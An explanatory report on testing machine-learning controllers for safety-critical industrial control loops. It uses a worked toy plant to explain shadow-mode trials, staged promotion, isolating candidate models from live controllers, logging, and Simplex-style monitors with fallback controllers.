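# Validated machine-learning models in safety-critical control loops, and shadow-mode testing of experimental models

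## Control loops, validated models and shadow mode

Industrial control systems keep equipment such as boilers, pumps and distillation columns at the conditions their operators want. Most of them run on simple formulas that engineers have understood for decades. Researchers and some plant owners now also use machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Where a wrong command could injure someone or wreck a machine, one precaution is to let only a model that has passed a defined set of tests send commands to the equipment. A newer or more complex model receives the same live measurements, and the system logs the commands it would have sent without carrying them out. This second model, called the candidate, runs in shadow mode. A decision to give it more authority is called a promotion.

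The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Its examples include chemical plant controls, train brakes and reactor shutdown systems. The report defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. Promoting a model from shadow mode to control therefore requires evidence of how often it will fail and how badly, which is much harder to collect than evidence that it usually works.

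### The control loop

In its 2023 guide to securing industrial computer systems, NIST, the US standards institute, describes a control loop as having three kinds of device. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command. The sensor then measures how the process responds, and the cycle repeats. This circular arrangement, called feedback, lets the controller correct unforeseen errors, and it also means that every command affects the readings on which the next command depends.

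Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. Each cycle has a deadline, because a late command responds to a state the plant is no longer in. Industrial loops need little data throughput, but many cannot tolerate long delays or jitter, the variation in delay between cycles. Loops can also be nested, and a slow outer loop may compute the set point that a fast inner loop is meant to hold.

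A small invented plant makes the arithmetic visible. Its whole state is one number, x, which could be the distance of a temperature from its set point. From one cycle to the next it follows the rule

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t)

where t counts cycles and u is the command. The actuator can deliver any u between -1 and 1. The plant suffers damage if x goes beyond 5 in either direction, so the safety limit is |x| = 5.

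With no command (u = 0), the error grows by 10 per cent each cycle, so after t cycles it is 1.1^t times its starting value. An error that starts at 1 passes the safety limit on the 17th cycle, and one that starts at 0.01 passes it on the 66th. Engineers call such a plant unstable, meaning that any error other than exactly zero keeps growing.

The live controller, the one whose output reaches the actuator, uses the rule u = -0.6x. Substituting it gives

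x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) - 0.6 x(t) = 0.5 x(t)

so the error halves at every cycle: 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The halving holds only while the actuator can deliver what the rule demands, that is, while |x| is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Farther out the actuator saturates. It pushes as hard as it can, and a positive error follows 1.1x - 1 instead. Starting from the safety limit, x goes 5, 4.5, 3.95, 3.35, 2.68, 1.95, 1.14, and only then does the halving begin. At x = 10 the strongest possible command merely cancels the growth, and beyond that point no controller could bring the plant back.

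### PID, model predictive control and the protection layer

The rule u = -0.6x is the simplest member of the family that dominates industry, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, write the PID command as a sum of three terms:

u = kp e + ki ∫ e dt + kd de/dt

Here e is the set point minus the measurement. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated past error, and the third to where the error is heading if its current trend continues. The gains kp, ki and kd set the weight of each term. The small plant's loop has a kp of 0.6 and no other terms, and it shows why the integral term matters. If a constant disturbance adds 0.1 to x at every cycle, the plant settles at 0.2 instead of 0, because each cycle halves x and adds 0.1, which leaves 0.2 unchanged. An integral term keeps adding to the command as long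 as any error remains, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero.

Åström and Murray cite a survey in which 97 per cent of more than 11,000 regulatory controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper used PID. In a separate survey of boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, only 1.9 per cent of controllers used anything more advanced than PID. The figures are not recent, but *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) still describes PID as the predominant method for regulatory control in chemical plants.

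Model predictive control (MPC) is the main advanced alternative to PID control. At each cycle, it uses an explicit mathematical model of the process to predict the effects of possible command sequences and chooses the one that best meets its objective within the plant's limits. It applies only the first command, then repeats the calculation with new readings. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that MPC requires heavy computation, has difficulty representing uncertainty and cannot optimise some highly nonlinear processes in time. MPC seldom replaces PID. Åström and Murray explain that advanced systems work in layers, with high-level controllers sending set points to PID controllers that connect directly to the sensors and actuators.

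A protection layer is distinct from ordinary control. Alarms alert an operator to a problem. Interlocks block an action or stop equipment under set conditions, for example by preventing a burner from starting without airflow. Emergency shutdown brings the whole process to a safe state. The best-known form of protection is what NIST and the standards call a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and final actuators and acts when a measurement crosses a threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate so that a fault in ordinary control could not disable it. Some newer products combine the two, but the safety part must still meet the same international standard. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly, and engineers grade the requirements for these systems from safety integrity level 1 to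 level 4, the strictest.

Engineers can use learned models at several levels of this hierarchy. Bloor and colleagues survey research in which a model tunes the gains of a PID controller, schedules set points for an MPC layer beneath it, or updates the MPC's process model as a catalyst loses activity. A model can also replace the controller outright. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for each, and adjusts its behaviour to improve the total.

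A model can be dangerous even when its role is indirect. In the small plant, any proportional gain between 0.1 and 2.1 brings a small error back to zero. If a tuning model chose 0.05, the error would grow by 5 per cent a cycle, and if it chose 2.2, the plant would swing from side to side without settling. In either case, the tuner would have made the loop unstable without sending a command to the actuator. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* warns that a better reward score in training does not make the resulting loop safe or robust. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard formulations of reinforcement learning do not guarantee stability either.

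Current official advice is to keep most learned models away from the actuators. In joint guidance with seven partner bodies on AI in industrial systems, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. They list a few uses inside local controllers, such as load balancing and spotting anomalies with small pre-trained models, but their examples at the supervisory levels are mostly models that analyse data and advise people. They also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is rarely deployed in continuous processes and attributes this to a lack of certification, although the Japanese company ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller to run part of a chemical plant.

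### What makes a model validated

In this report, a model is "validated" only if it is a fixed version with evidence that it meets stated requirements within a stated operating domain. This meaning is narrower than in everyday machine learning, where developers use a "validation dataset" to choose between versions during training.

*Annex 22*, a draft from the medicines inspectors' body PIC/S, covers AI under the rules of good manufacturing practice. It applies only to static models, whose parameters no longer change, that give identical outputs for identical inputs. The manufacturer must describe the intended use and the full range of inputs, including rare variations. Before testing starts, an expert in the process must set acceptance criteria that require the model to perform at least as well as whatever it replaces. If the test data come from the same pool as the training data, the people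 who train the model must never have had access to the test data. The draft's examples concern sorting and prediction, such as accepting or rejecting a product, so anyone who applies it to a controller has to add requirements about behaviour over time. The exclusion of adaptive models may be relaxed. The European Medicines Agency began to reassess it after a public consultation in 2025, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a trade-press notice of a workshop in mid-2026.

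The small plant's live controller meets the definition. The version is u = -0.6x, the requirement is that the error halve at each cycle, and the evidence is one line of algebra. The domain is |x| up to 1.67 on a plant whose uncorrected error grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. Outside that domain the claim is false, as the slow return from 5 shows. The claim also stops holding if the plant changes. If wear raises the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.3, the unchanged controller shrinks the error by only 30 per cent a cycle. Engineers call such a change drift. PIC/S therefore asks manufacturers to monitor whether inputs still fall within the described range, and to consider a retest after any change to the model, the system around it or the process.

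Freezing the model's version prevents it from learning from data it receives in service. Retraining produces a new candidate, and the evidence for the old version does not automatically apply to it. This is much of the reason for running a second model alongside the first.

### From offline tests to full operation

Candidate models usually move toward control of the system in stages. The names and number of stages vary between companies, and a team may skip a stage or return to an earlier one, but the order below is typical.

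| Stage | What the candidate receives | What moves the real actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Stored examples | Nothing |
| Simulator | Simulated readings that respond to its commands | Nothing |
| Replay of past data | Old plant readings, in sequence | Nothing; the history is already settled |
| Shadow mode | Live readings | The live controller |
| Advisory mode | Live readings | The live controller, plus any advice that operators apply |
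| Limited closed-loop operation | Live readings that its own commands help to shape | The candidate, within tight bounds |
| Full operation with rollback | Live readings that its own commands help to shape | The candidate, with the earlier version on standby |

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook whose examples come from communication networks, describes a similar sequence of stages, with safety metrics and rollback criteria for every stage. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell plant owners to start on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic non-production systems, including hardware in the loop (real control hardware connected to a simulated process), before any test in production.

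A controller that learns from a fixed log may meet combinations of state and action that the log barely contains, a problem that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes as distribution shift. Under the small plant's live controller, every log entry for x = 1 shows u = -0.6, so the log holds no direct observation of what -0.9 would do there, however many entries it has. A simulator can show the effect of -0.9, to the extent that its equations are right. It also allows cleaner comparisons than a plant does. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared a learned controller with a rule-based one from identical starting states in simulation. On the real system, the starting states differed between runs, which made the comparison less clear.

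Replay uses real data again, but without feedback from the controller's actions. In *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025), the test program reads a state from the production history, gets the controller's recommendation, and then moves to the next recorded state whatever the recommendation was. The paper calls this "advisor mode", although no operator receives any advice. Suppose the small plant's log shows x = 1, then 0.5. A candidate that proposes -0.9 at x = 1 would have produced 0.2, but its next input is still 0.5.

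Shadow mode shares that limitation, since the live controller determines every reading the candidate gets. But it also shows how the candidate handles current feedstock, sensor faults and late readings, and how long it takes to compute under real load. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured the benefit for software upgrades to embodied agents, AI systems that act through a physical body. Isolated "sandbox" tests found 60 per cent of the detected regressions, and shadow running found the other 40 per cent. Upgrades that erratically retried failed actions passed the sandbox tests every time, and the problem appeared only under live timing. The percentages depend on that experiment's mix of faults and should not be applied to a refinery, but one would expect isolated tests to miss timing faults.

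Since a shadow log never contains the result of the candidate's own action, analysts must estimate that result. Bista proposes a risk score for each moment, calculated as the predicted cost of the candidate's action minus that of the live controller's action. A positive score means the candidate looks riskier, and shadow running continues until the score is stable across different loads and failures. The score depends entirely on the cost predictor, which is itself a model and needs its own validation.

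### Advisory mode, canaries and A/B tests

In advisory mode, unlike shadow mode, operators see the candidate's output and may act on it, although people often use "shadow" for any trial in which the new model lacks direct control. Imubit's *Industrial Machine Learning in Process Plant Operations*, a vendor's account, presents advisory mode as a way to build operators' trust before closed-loop control. The log now includes the plant's response to the candidate's recommendations, but only to those that operators accepted, so a good record may reflect their judgement as much as the model's quality. Advisory mode also adds the risk that a tired operator will follow bad advice, whereas a bad output in a shadow log harms nobody. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills needed to catch such advice.

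Canary releases and A/B tests go further than shadow mode because the new model acts. *Shadow Mode and Canary Deployment for ML Models*, a guide for web software, explains that a canary sends a percentage of real users to the new model, compares their outcomes with a control group's, and rolls back automatically if the results are significantly worse. An A/B test also divides users between versions, mainly to measure which does better. This suits websites because one visitor's page rarely affects the next visitor's, but a reactor has a single state that every command changes, so it can't be divided between models as users can.

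The industrial counterpart is limited closed-loop operation. Engineers may restrict the candidate to one of several units, a narrow band of commands or a few staffed hours, with a runtime monitor that can switch to a simpler fallback controller. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes such a trial. After a fallback intervention, the learned controller resumed once the temperature had returned to its permitted range.

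Rollback also undoes less in a plant than on a website. It restores the old software at once but leaves the process in whatever state the candidate brought it to. If the small plant is at x = 4 when the live controller resumes control, the actuator must run at full strength for four cycles before the error starts to halve.

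## Keeping the experimental model from disturbing the live loop

A candidate in shadow mode sends nothing to the actuators, but it usually shares a processor, memory, a network or another resource with the live controller. If it uses too much of a shared resource, the live controller can miss its deadline. The candidate's incoming data connection can also give an attacker or a faulty program a way into the control system.

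Two incidents at US nuclear plants show how such harm can happen, although neither involved machine learning. In August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry manually shut down a reactor after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2007) reported that heavy traffic on the plant's internal network had made the pump controllers unresponsive. Every device on such a network spends time reading each broadcast packet, even one meant for another device. The plant's owner could not establish where the traffic had started. It disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor. The NRC wrote in a later letter that the safety systems had worked as designed.

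At the Hatch plant in March 2008, an engineer updated a business-network computer that, like a shadow model, was only meant to monitor data from a control system. The new software also synchronised data between the two systems. When the computer restarted, Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post*, it reset the data on the control system, and the safety systems misinterpreted the missing values as a drop in cooling water. The reactor was shut down for 48 hours.

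### Deadlines and worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take to run on a given machine, for any permitted input and any state of the hardware. To show that a controller always meets its deadline, engineers need an upper limit on this time and on the time the program spends waiting for other programs. An average response time doesn't give them that limit, and it doesn't measure jitter, the variation in delay. They need to limit jitter too, because a controller tuned for a steady delay can perform poorly when the delay varies.

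The small plant from the previous section shows what lateness does. Its controller, u = -0.6x, halves the error at each cycle if its commands arrive on time. If every command arrives one cycle late, the error overshoots zero and swings back and forth, but it still dies away. If every command arrives two cycles late, the plant follows

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) - 0.6 x(t-2)

An error of 1 grows to 1.21 before the first command takes effect and reaches -1.26 five cycles later. Over time, the swings grow by about 0.4 per cent a cycle. Neither the controller's formula nor the plant has changed, but the evidence that validated the loop no longer applies.

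General-purpose operating systems such as Linux make such delays hard to rule out because they divide processor time among many programs. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the control computers of DIII-D, a US fusion experiment. One of their neural networks had to run 1,000 times a second and needed about a third of a millisecond each time. With one competing program on the same processor core, it missed no deadlines. With four, it missed 19,935 out of 20,000, and its median response time rose to 5.3 seconds. A team that adds one shadow model without trouble therefore can't assume that a few more will be harmless. Running the network on a graphics processor (GPU) barely helped, presumably because a program on the crowded core still had to start each calculation. Giving the network real-time priority, which makes the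 operating system run it ahead of ordinary programs, stopped the misses.

Giving the live controller priority does not remove every conflict. Programs on separate cores often share a cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) explains that a program on one core can push another program's data out of this cache, forcing the second program to fetch it again from slower memory. Engineers can reserve part of the cache for the live controller or cap how fast other programs use memory. According to *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024), researchers have long studied both remedies but had until recently paid little attention to the bandwidth of the cache itself.

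Keeping models from disturbing each other is even harder on a GPU. A GPU runs a model as a series of small jobs called kernels, and on the one at DIII-D a kernel that has started runs until it finishes, so a fast model may have to wait for a slow one. Nine of the DIII-D models shared the GPU without missing a deadline, but when Chen and colleagues added two larger models, the models that ran 1,000 times a second missed 8.8 per cent of their deadlines. Giving the fast models priority did not solve the problem. Merging all the models that ran at the same rate into one program prevented the missed deadlines, but the fastest group then took up 82 per cent of its cycle.

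Removing work from a GPU can also make the remaining models miss deadlines. When the researchers moved the fast models to an ordinary processor, the GPU idled between jobs and lowered its clock speed. One of the large models then missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines, although it had missed none while sharing the GPU with the fast models. Operators who run live and shadow models on the same GPU therefore need to test the live model's timing with and without the shadow model. The DIII-D tests used random numbers as inputs and did not control a plasma.

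Logging can also disturb the live loop's timing. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found that background work on the main processor added jitter to a GPU model, even when the program that launched the model had a core to itself. The paper counts logging as background work. The interference came through the operating system, the GPU's driver and shared memory. Work on mathematical limits for GPU timing is still at an early stage. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) proposes a method for calculating the worst-case timing of GPU tasks whose kernels depend on one another, and its authors knew of no earlier analysis of this kind.

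### Copying data out without letting commands in

The simplest way to avoid these conflicts is to give the candidate its own computer. The plant then has to copy live readings to that computer without adding much work for the controller or its network. NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, recommends a second communication channel for monitoring and optimisation, separate from the one used for control. Because the channel does not affect the existing control system, owners can add it to old plants. A security gateway between the two areas lets data flow out of the control system without weakening its security, according to Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*.

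The strictest kind of gateway is a data diode, which has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. Even an attacker who takes over the candidate's computer cannot send a packet back through the diode. The receiver can't acknowledge packets or request lost ones, so the sender should number the packets to make gaps visible. Where a physical diode is impractical, engineers can block writes in software, with a read-only account and a firewall that rejects commands. Software settings can change during an update, so it makes sense to test the block by trying to write through it, and to repeat the test after each change.

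*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a software restriction of this sort at two gas power plants. The assistant helps engineers investigate alarms and shutdowns. It reads from the alarm server and the historian, the database that archives plant readings, but cannot write to the control system. Site policy forbids data from leaving the plant, so the whole assistant runs on one local server. For plants that let data leave, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise pushing it out of the control network instead of giving the AI system lasting access to that network.

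Response times measured on a powerful separate server are a poor guide to whether the candidate would meet its deadlines on the plant's own control hardware. Before promoting it to that hardware, the team would have to repeat the timing tests there, with all the other programs running.

### Matching and logging the outputs

To compare the candidate with the live controller, analysts must pair outputs that respond to the same reading. Clock times alone may not be enough, because a clock that runs fast by only 0.001 per cent gains almost a second a day, which is hundreds of cycles in a fast loop. Engineers can synchronise the clocks regularly, but it is safer to also attach the live controller's cycle number to each set of readings. Similarly, *MARS* (2026), a system for detecting tampering, runs a virtual copy of an industrial controller beside the live one and matches the two by control cycle,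 not by the timestamps of individual programs. When it searches for the program behind a suspicious change, it also checks the cycles immediately before and after, in case the match is slightly off.

A one-cycle mismatch is enough to spoil a comparison. Suppose the candidate is an exact copy of the live controller, and the error in the small plant falls from 1 to 0.5. If the candidate's data arrive one cycle late, it proposes -0.6 while the live controller sends -0.3. An analyst who paired these outputs by arrival time would find a large disagreement between identical models.

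A log that may later support a promotion needs at least these entries:

| Entry for each cycle | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| Cycle number and time of the sensor reading | To pair the candidate's output with the right live command |
| Time the data arrived and time the output was ready | To find late outputs |
| Inputs exactly as the candidate received them, with faulty or missing readings marked | To repeat the calculation |
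| Candidate's output before and after any limits on it | To find bad commands that the limits would hide |
| Live command and measured position of the actuator | To compare the proposal with what the plant did |
| Operating mode, alarms and manual overrides | To separate normal cycles from unusual ones |
| Versions of both controllers and of the software around them | To know which model the evidence concerns |

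The log also needs an entry for any cycle in which the candidate crashed or failed to answer. Otherwise its worst cycles are missing from the record and its average performance looks better than it was. The timing entries may also be wrong. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) put a small AI computer under heavy memory and storage load and found that the timing record could fail while the model kept running. The study checked its measurements against an external hardware clock, which is a sensible precaution when the results will be used to judge whether a model can meet a deadline.

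The version record must cover more than the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GPU software used a less precise number format by default, and that three of their models then differed from a reference calculation by more than the permitted amount, even though the parameters were the same. Randomness can also make a result hard to repeat. The sample code for shadow testing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the candidate choose its action deterministically, so the same input should give the same output each time.

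### When copied inputs make the test unrepresentative

Even a complete log can be misleading if the candidate's inputs differ from those it would receive if it were in control. A historian may store averages instead of every reading. If a faulty sensor reads 5 for one cycle and 1 for the next nine, the average is 1.4. The live controller has to handle the spike, while a candidate fed from the historian receives only a slightly high value. A buffer that puts late readings back in order has a similar effect, and could hide the timing faults that *Governed Capability Evolution* found only in shadow runs.

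Candidates that remember past errors have a further problem, because the plant never responds to their commands. Suppose the small plant again faces the constant disturbance that leaves its error at 0.2 under the live controller. The candidate uses the same rule plus an integral term:

u = -0.6x - 0.1 × (sum of past values of x)

This candidate would bring the error to zero if it were in command. In shadow mode the error stays at 0.2, so the sum keeps growing and the proposed command moves by 0.02 each cycle. After 44 cycles it has gone from -0.12 to -1, the actuator's limit. An analyst might conclude that the controller is dangerous, when the test arrangement alone caused the drift. But giving it command at that moment would be dangerous, because the actuator would respond to a small error at full strength. Control engineers avoid this by repeatedly resetting the inactive controller's memory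 to agree with the live command.

### A pendulum and a rover on shared hardware

Some machines have no room for a second computer. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested a way to run an untrusted neural network and safety-critical software on one chip. Their network normally controls the system, so these were not shadow-mode trials, but the isolation problem is the same. Three of the seven authors have financial or employment ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the software used to isolate the two.

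That software is a real-time hypervisor, which divides one computer into virtual machines and assigns each its own processor cores and memory. The "rich domain" runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe domain" reads the critical sensors, drives the motors, and contains a fallback controller and a runtime monitor. At each cycle, the safe domain passes sensor data to the network, receives its output, and selects either the network's command or the fallback controller's. The network has no direct route to the motors. The same arrangement would run the network in shadow mode if the monitor always selected the fallback controller.

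The pendulum was a rod on the end of a motor-driven arm, which the controller had to keep upright. The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds and the monitor every 2. The researchers had trained the tiny, 769-parameter network in a simulator. Across 10,000 samples, none of the safe domain's own steps took more than 4 microseconds. The round trip to Linux, including the network's calculation, took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds.

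The slowest trip therefore met the 4,000-microsecond deadline with only 24 microseconds to spare. The measurements don't prove that no trip could be slower. At one sample per cycle, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds, and a loop this fast completes 21.6 million cycles a day. The design does allow for late messages, because the monitor checks both whether the network's latest message is fresh and whether the rod is close to falling.

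When the researchers pushed the pendulum to test the monitor, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, and the network took over again once the rod was steady. The monitor checked the rod's current state and did not predict the next one, partly because time was so short. The researchers acknowledge that one bad command could in principle move the rod beyond recovery before the monitor reacted, though this never happened in the experiments.

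The rover drove along a 20-metre laboratory corridor with two turns. Its loop ran every 100 milliseconds, as often as its laser scanner delivered distances. The domains exchanged messages through two one-way memory buffers, and each domain could write to only one of them. More than 99 per cent of 10,000 test messages made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less, and the full cycle met its deadline in all 3,000 measurements. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safe domain limited its speed first to 1.5 metres a second and then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

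Nesti and colleagues first sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres a second, and the limits stopped it in time. When they then threw a cardboard box in front of it during a normal run, the safe domain triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands through a channel they had built for the purpose. The rover weaved more than usual, but the speed limits kept it under control and it finished the course without an emergency stop. Nesti and colleagues concede that this might not count as a proper cyberattack. The test changed the network's output but did not try to break through the hypervisor.

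These results show that the design can work, but the experiments left out most of what makes a plant difficult. They injected no timing faults, such as a flood of memory traffic from the Linux side, so they did not deliberately stress the isolation. Both networks were small enough to run without a GPU, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work. The two domains also shared a chip and a hypervisor, so a failure of either component could disable both the network and its fallback. Unlike a rover, which can simply stop, a chemical reactor may keep heating after its controls shut down. A plant also has many connected loops and runs for years as its sensors age and its equipment wears.

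## Proofs: monitors, fallback controllers and verified networks

Separate hardware can stop a candidate from delaying the live controller, but it doesn't make the candidate's commands safer. Before those commands reach an actuator, a plant owner may want a mathematical proof that they can't cause damage. A proof can cover every state in a range, including states that never occurred in testing. Most researchers seeking such proofs leave the candidate unverified and prove that a simpler system around it will step in early enough. Others try to prove that the candidate itself, usually a neural network, behaves safely.

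### The Simplex architecture

The best-known surrounding system is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The pendulum and rover in the previous section used it. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the machine. At each cycle, a verified monitor applies a switching rule to determine whether a simpler, verified fallback should take over.

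*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) proposed the Simplex design as a way to upgrade control software while a factory kept running. It describes a research department that improved a product's yield on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. The usual protection against computer faults was to run copies of a program on several machines and take a majority vote, but voting hinders upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Simplex drops the vote on identical outputs and lets two controllers send different commands, provided that both keep the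 plant within its requirements.

The 1995 upgrade procedure already included a shadow mode, in which the new controller's output is "monitored but not used". Once that output has settled, the system turns the old controller off and the new one on. A controller with an integral term, like the one in the previous section, might never settle while another controller is in command. To demonstrate the design, Sha and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into its controller as it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing.

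Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* generalised the idea. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha explained it with a sorting example in a 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the example, a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but engineers have proved a slower one correct. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange a list but not alter the items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct either way.

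Control is harder than sorting because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. In Sha's approach, the monitor only has to establish that the command will leave the plant in a state from which the fallback controller can still recover.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. This is a limited precedent for machine learning, since both controllers are conventional flight software. The later paper *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* makes a stronger claim, relevant to promotion, that the architecture permits the use of complex, untrusted controllers without verifying or certifying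 them.

### Recoverable sets

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still return the plant safely to rest. Serry and Liu (2024) use the term "safe domain of attraction" for the states that a system is guaranteed to bring back to a chosen resting point without breaking its safety limits. The safety condition is needed because a fallback may also bring the plant back from states that are already unsafe. Suppose the small plant's fallback is the live controller from the first section, u = -0.6x, with the command limited to between -1 and 1. It eventually brings any error below 10 back to zero, but an error of 8 is already past the safety limit of 5. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) take the region that the fallback can stabilise, remove the unsafe states, and require that the fallback keep the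 plant within the remaining states. For the small plant, that gives every state with |x| up to 5.

Few real plants allow such a simple calculation. One general method uses a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the plant's state that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and away from the resting point it falls at every step under the fallback. A plant that starts with this number below some level therefore stays below that level. For the small plant, V = x² works. An error of 5 gives V = 25, and one cycle of the fallback reduces V to 4.5² = 20.25. V also falls for every other error between zero and 10, so a plant that starts with V at most 25, which means |x| ≤ 5, stays within that range under the fallback.

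Finding a good Lyapunov function is the hard part. Engineers often approximate the plant by a linear system and search for a quadratic function. The resulting estimate of the recoverable set is an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and can be much smaller than the true set. In the small plant, an analysis based on the linear rule u = -0.6x would hold only up to |x| = 1.67, where the actuator saturates, and would certify only a third of the true range. Researchers are still developing ways to enlarge these estimates. *Estimation of Regions of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems via Coordinate-Transformed TS Models* (Sel, Koruturk and Sayar, 2026) enlarges them by analysing the same system in transformed coordinates.

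Reachability analysis computes where the plant could go from any state in a given set. If the error starts anywhere from 1.67 to 5, it lies between 0.83 and 4.5 after one cycle of the fallback and below 1.67 after six, without ever passing 5. The calculation therefore extends the small certified range to the full one. With more variables, the sets become curved, and the computer has to enclose them in simpler shapes. Each enclosure adds some states that the plant can't reach, and the excess builds up from step to step.

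Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, combined the two methods for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They first certified a small core region, then used reachability analysis to add states from which the fallback is guaranteed to reach the core. They did these calculations in advance, and one fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop even though the robot's state had only two variables, its distance from the path and its heading error. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) instead predicted the system's path under the fallback while the system was running, and let the system leave its small verified region as long as that path led back inside.

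### When the monitor has to switch

Now let a candidate control the small plant, with a monitor that looks only at the state. The worst thing the candidate can do with a positive error is push it up at full strength, which takes x to 1.1x + 1. The fallback can still recover if the result is within 5:

1.1|x| + 1 ≤ 5, so |x| ≤ 4/1.1, or about 3.64

The monitor can leave the candidate in command for another cycle, whatever the candidate does, unless the error is above that threshold, in which case the fallback must take over. In the worst case, the candidate pushes the error from 3.64 to exactly 5, and the fallback then brings it back to 4.5.

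An unmeasured disturbance lowers the threshold at which the monitor must switch. If the disturbance can increase the error by up to 0.2 each cycle, the condition becomes 1.1|x| + 1.2 ≤ 5, and the threshold falls to about 3.45. Engineers also have to check the fallback again. It still reduces an error of 5, to 4.7 at worst. With disturbances of up to 0.6, however, the error could grow from 5 to 5.1 under the fallback. The recoverable set would then shrink to |x| ≤ 4, and the threshold would fall to 2.18.

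The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the candidate. If it uses the same threshold in both directions, a bad candidate can cause rapid switching, or chattering. For example, if the error is 3.7 and the candidate always sends +1, the fallback brings the error down to 3.07, the candidate pushes it up to 4.38, the fallback takes two cycles to bring it down to 3.20, and the candidate pushes it up to 4.52. The error never passes 5, but the actuator swings between its extremes every cycle or two and wears out. In some systems, switching between two controllers that are each stable can make the plant unstable.

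Their 2025 paper recommends a minimum time, or dwell time, before the fallback hands control back. The 2026 robot system by Jäger and colleagues instead waits until the robot is inside the core region. If the small plant's monitor waits for an error below 1, the fallback keeps command for four cycles after taking over at an error of 3.7. Neither rule fixes a bad candidate, which will trigger another takeover each time it regains control. A well-designed monitor would also count takeovers and lock the candidate out after too many.

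### Checking each proposed command

A monitor that uses only the state must allow for the worst possible command. A safety filter, sometimes called a shield, checks the command that the candidate proposes. In the small plant, it would accept any u for which |1.1x + u| ≤ 5. At x = 4, the state-based monitor would already have switched to the fallback, but the filter accepts any command up to 0.6. Even at x = 5, it accepts commands between -1 and -0.5, so a candidate that steers sensibly near the limit keeps control.

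When a command fails the check, many filters change it as little as possible, which can leave the plant at the edge of the safe region. If the candidate proposes +1 at x = 5, the smallest sufficient change is to send -0.5, which holds the error at exactly 5 for as long as the candidate keeps proposing +1. The fallback controller would instead reduce the error.

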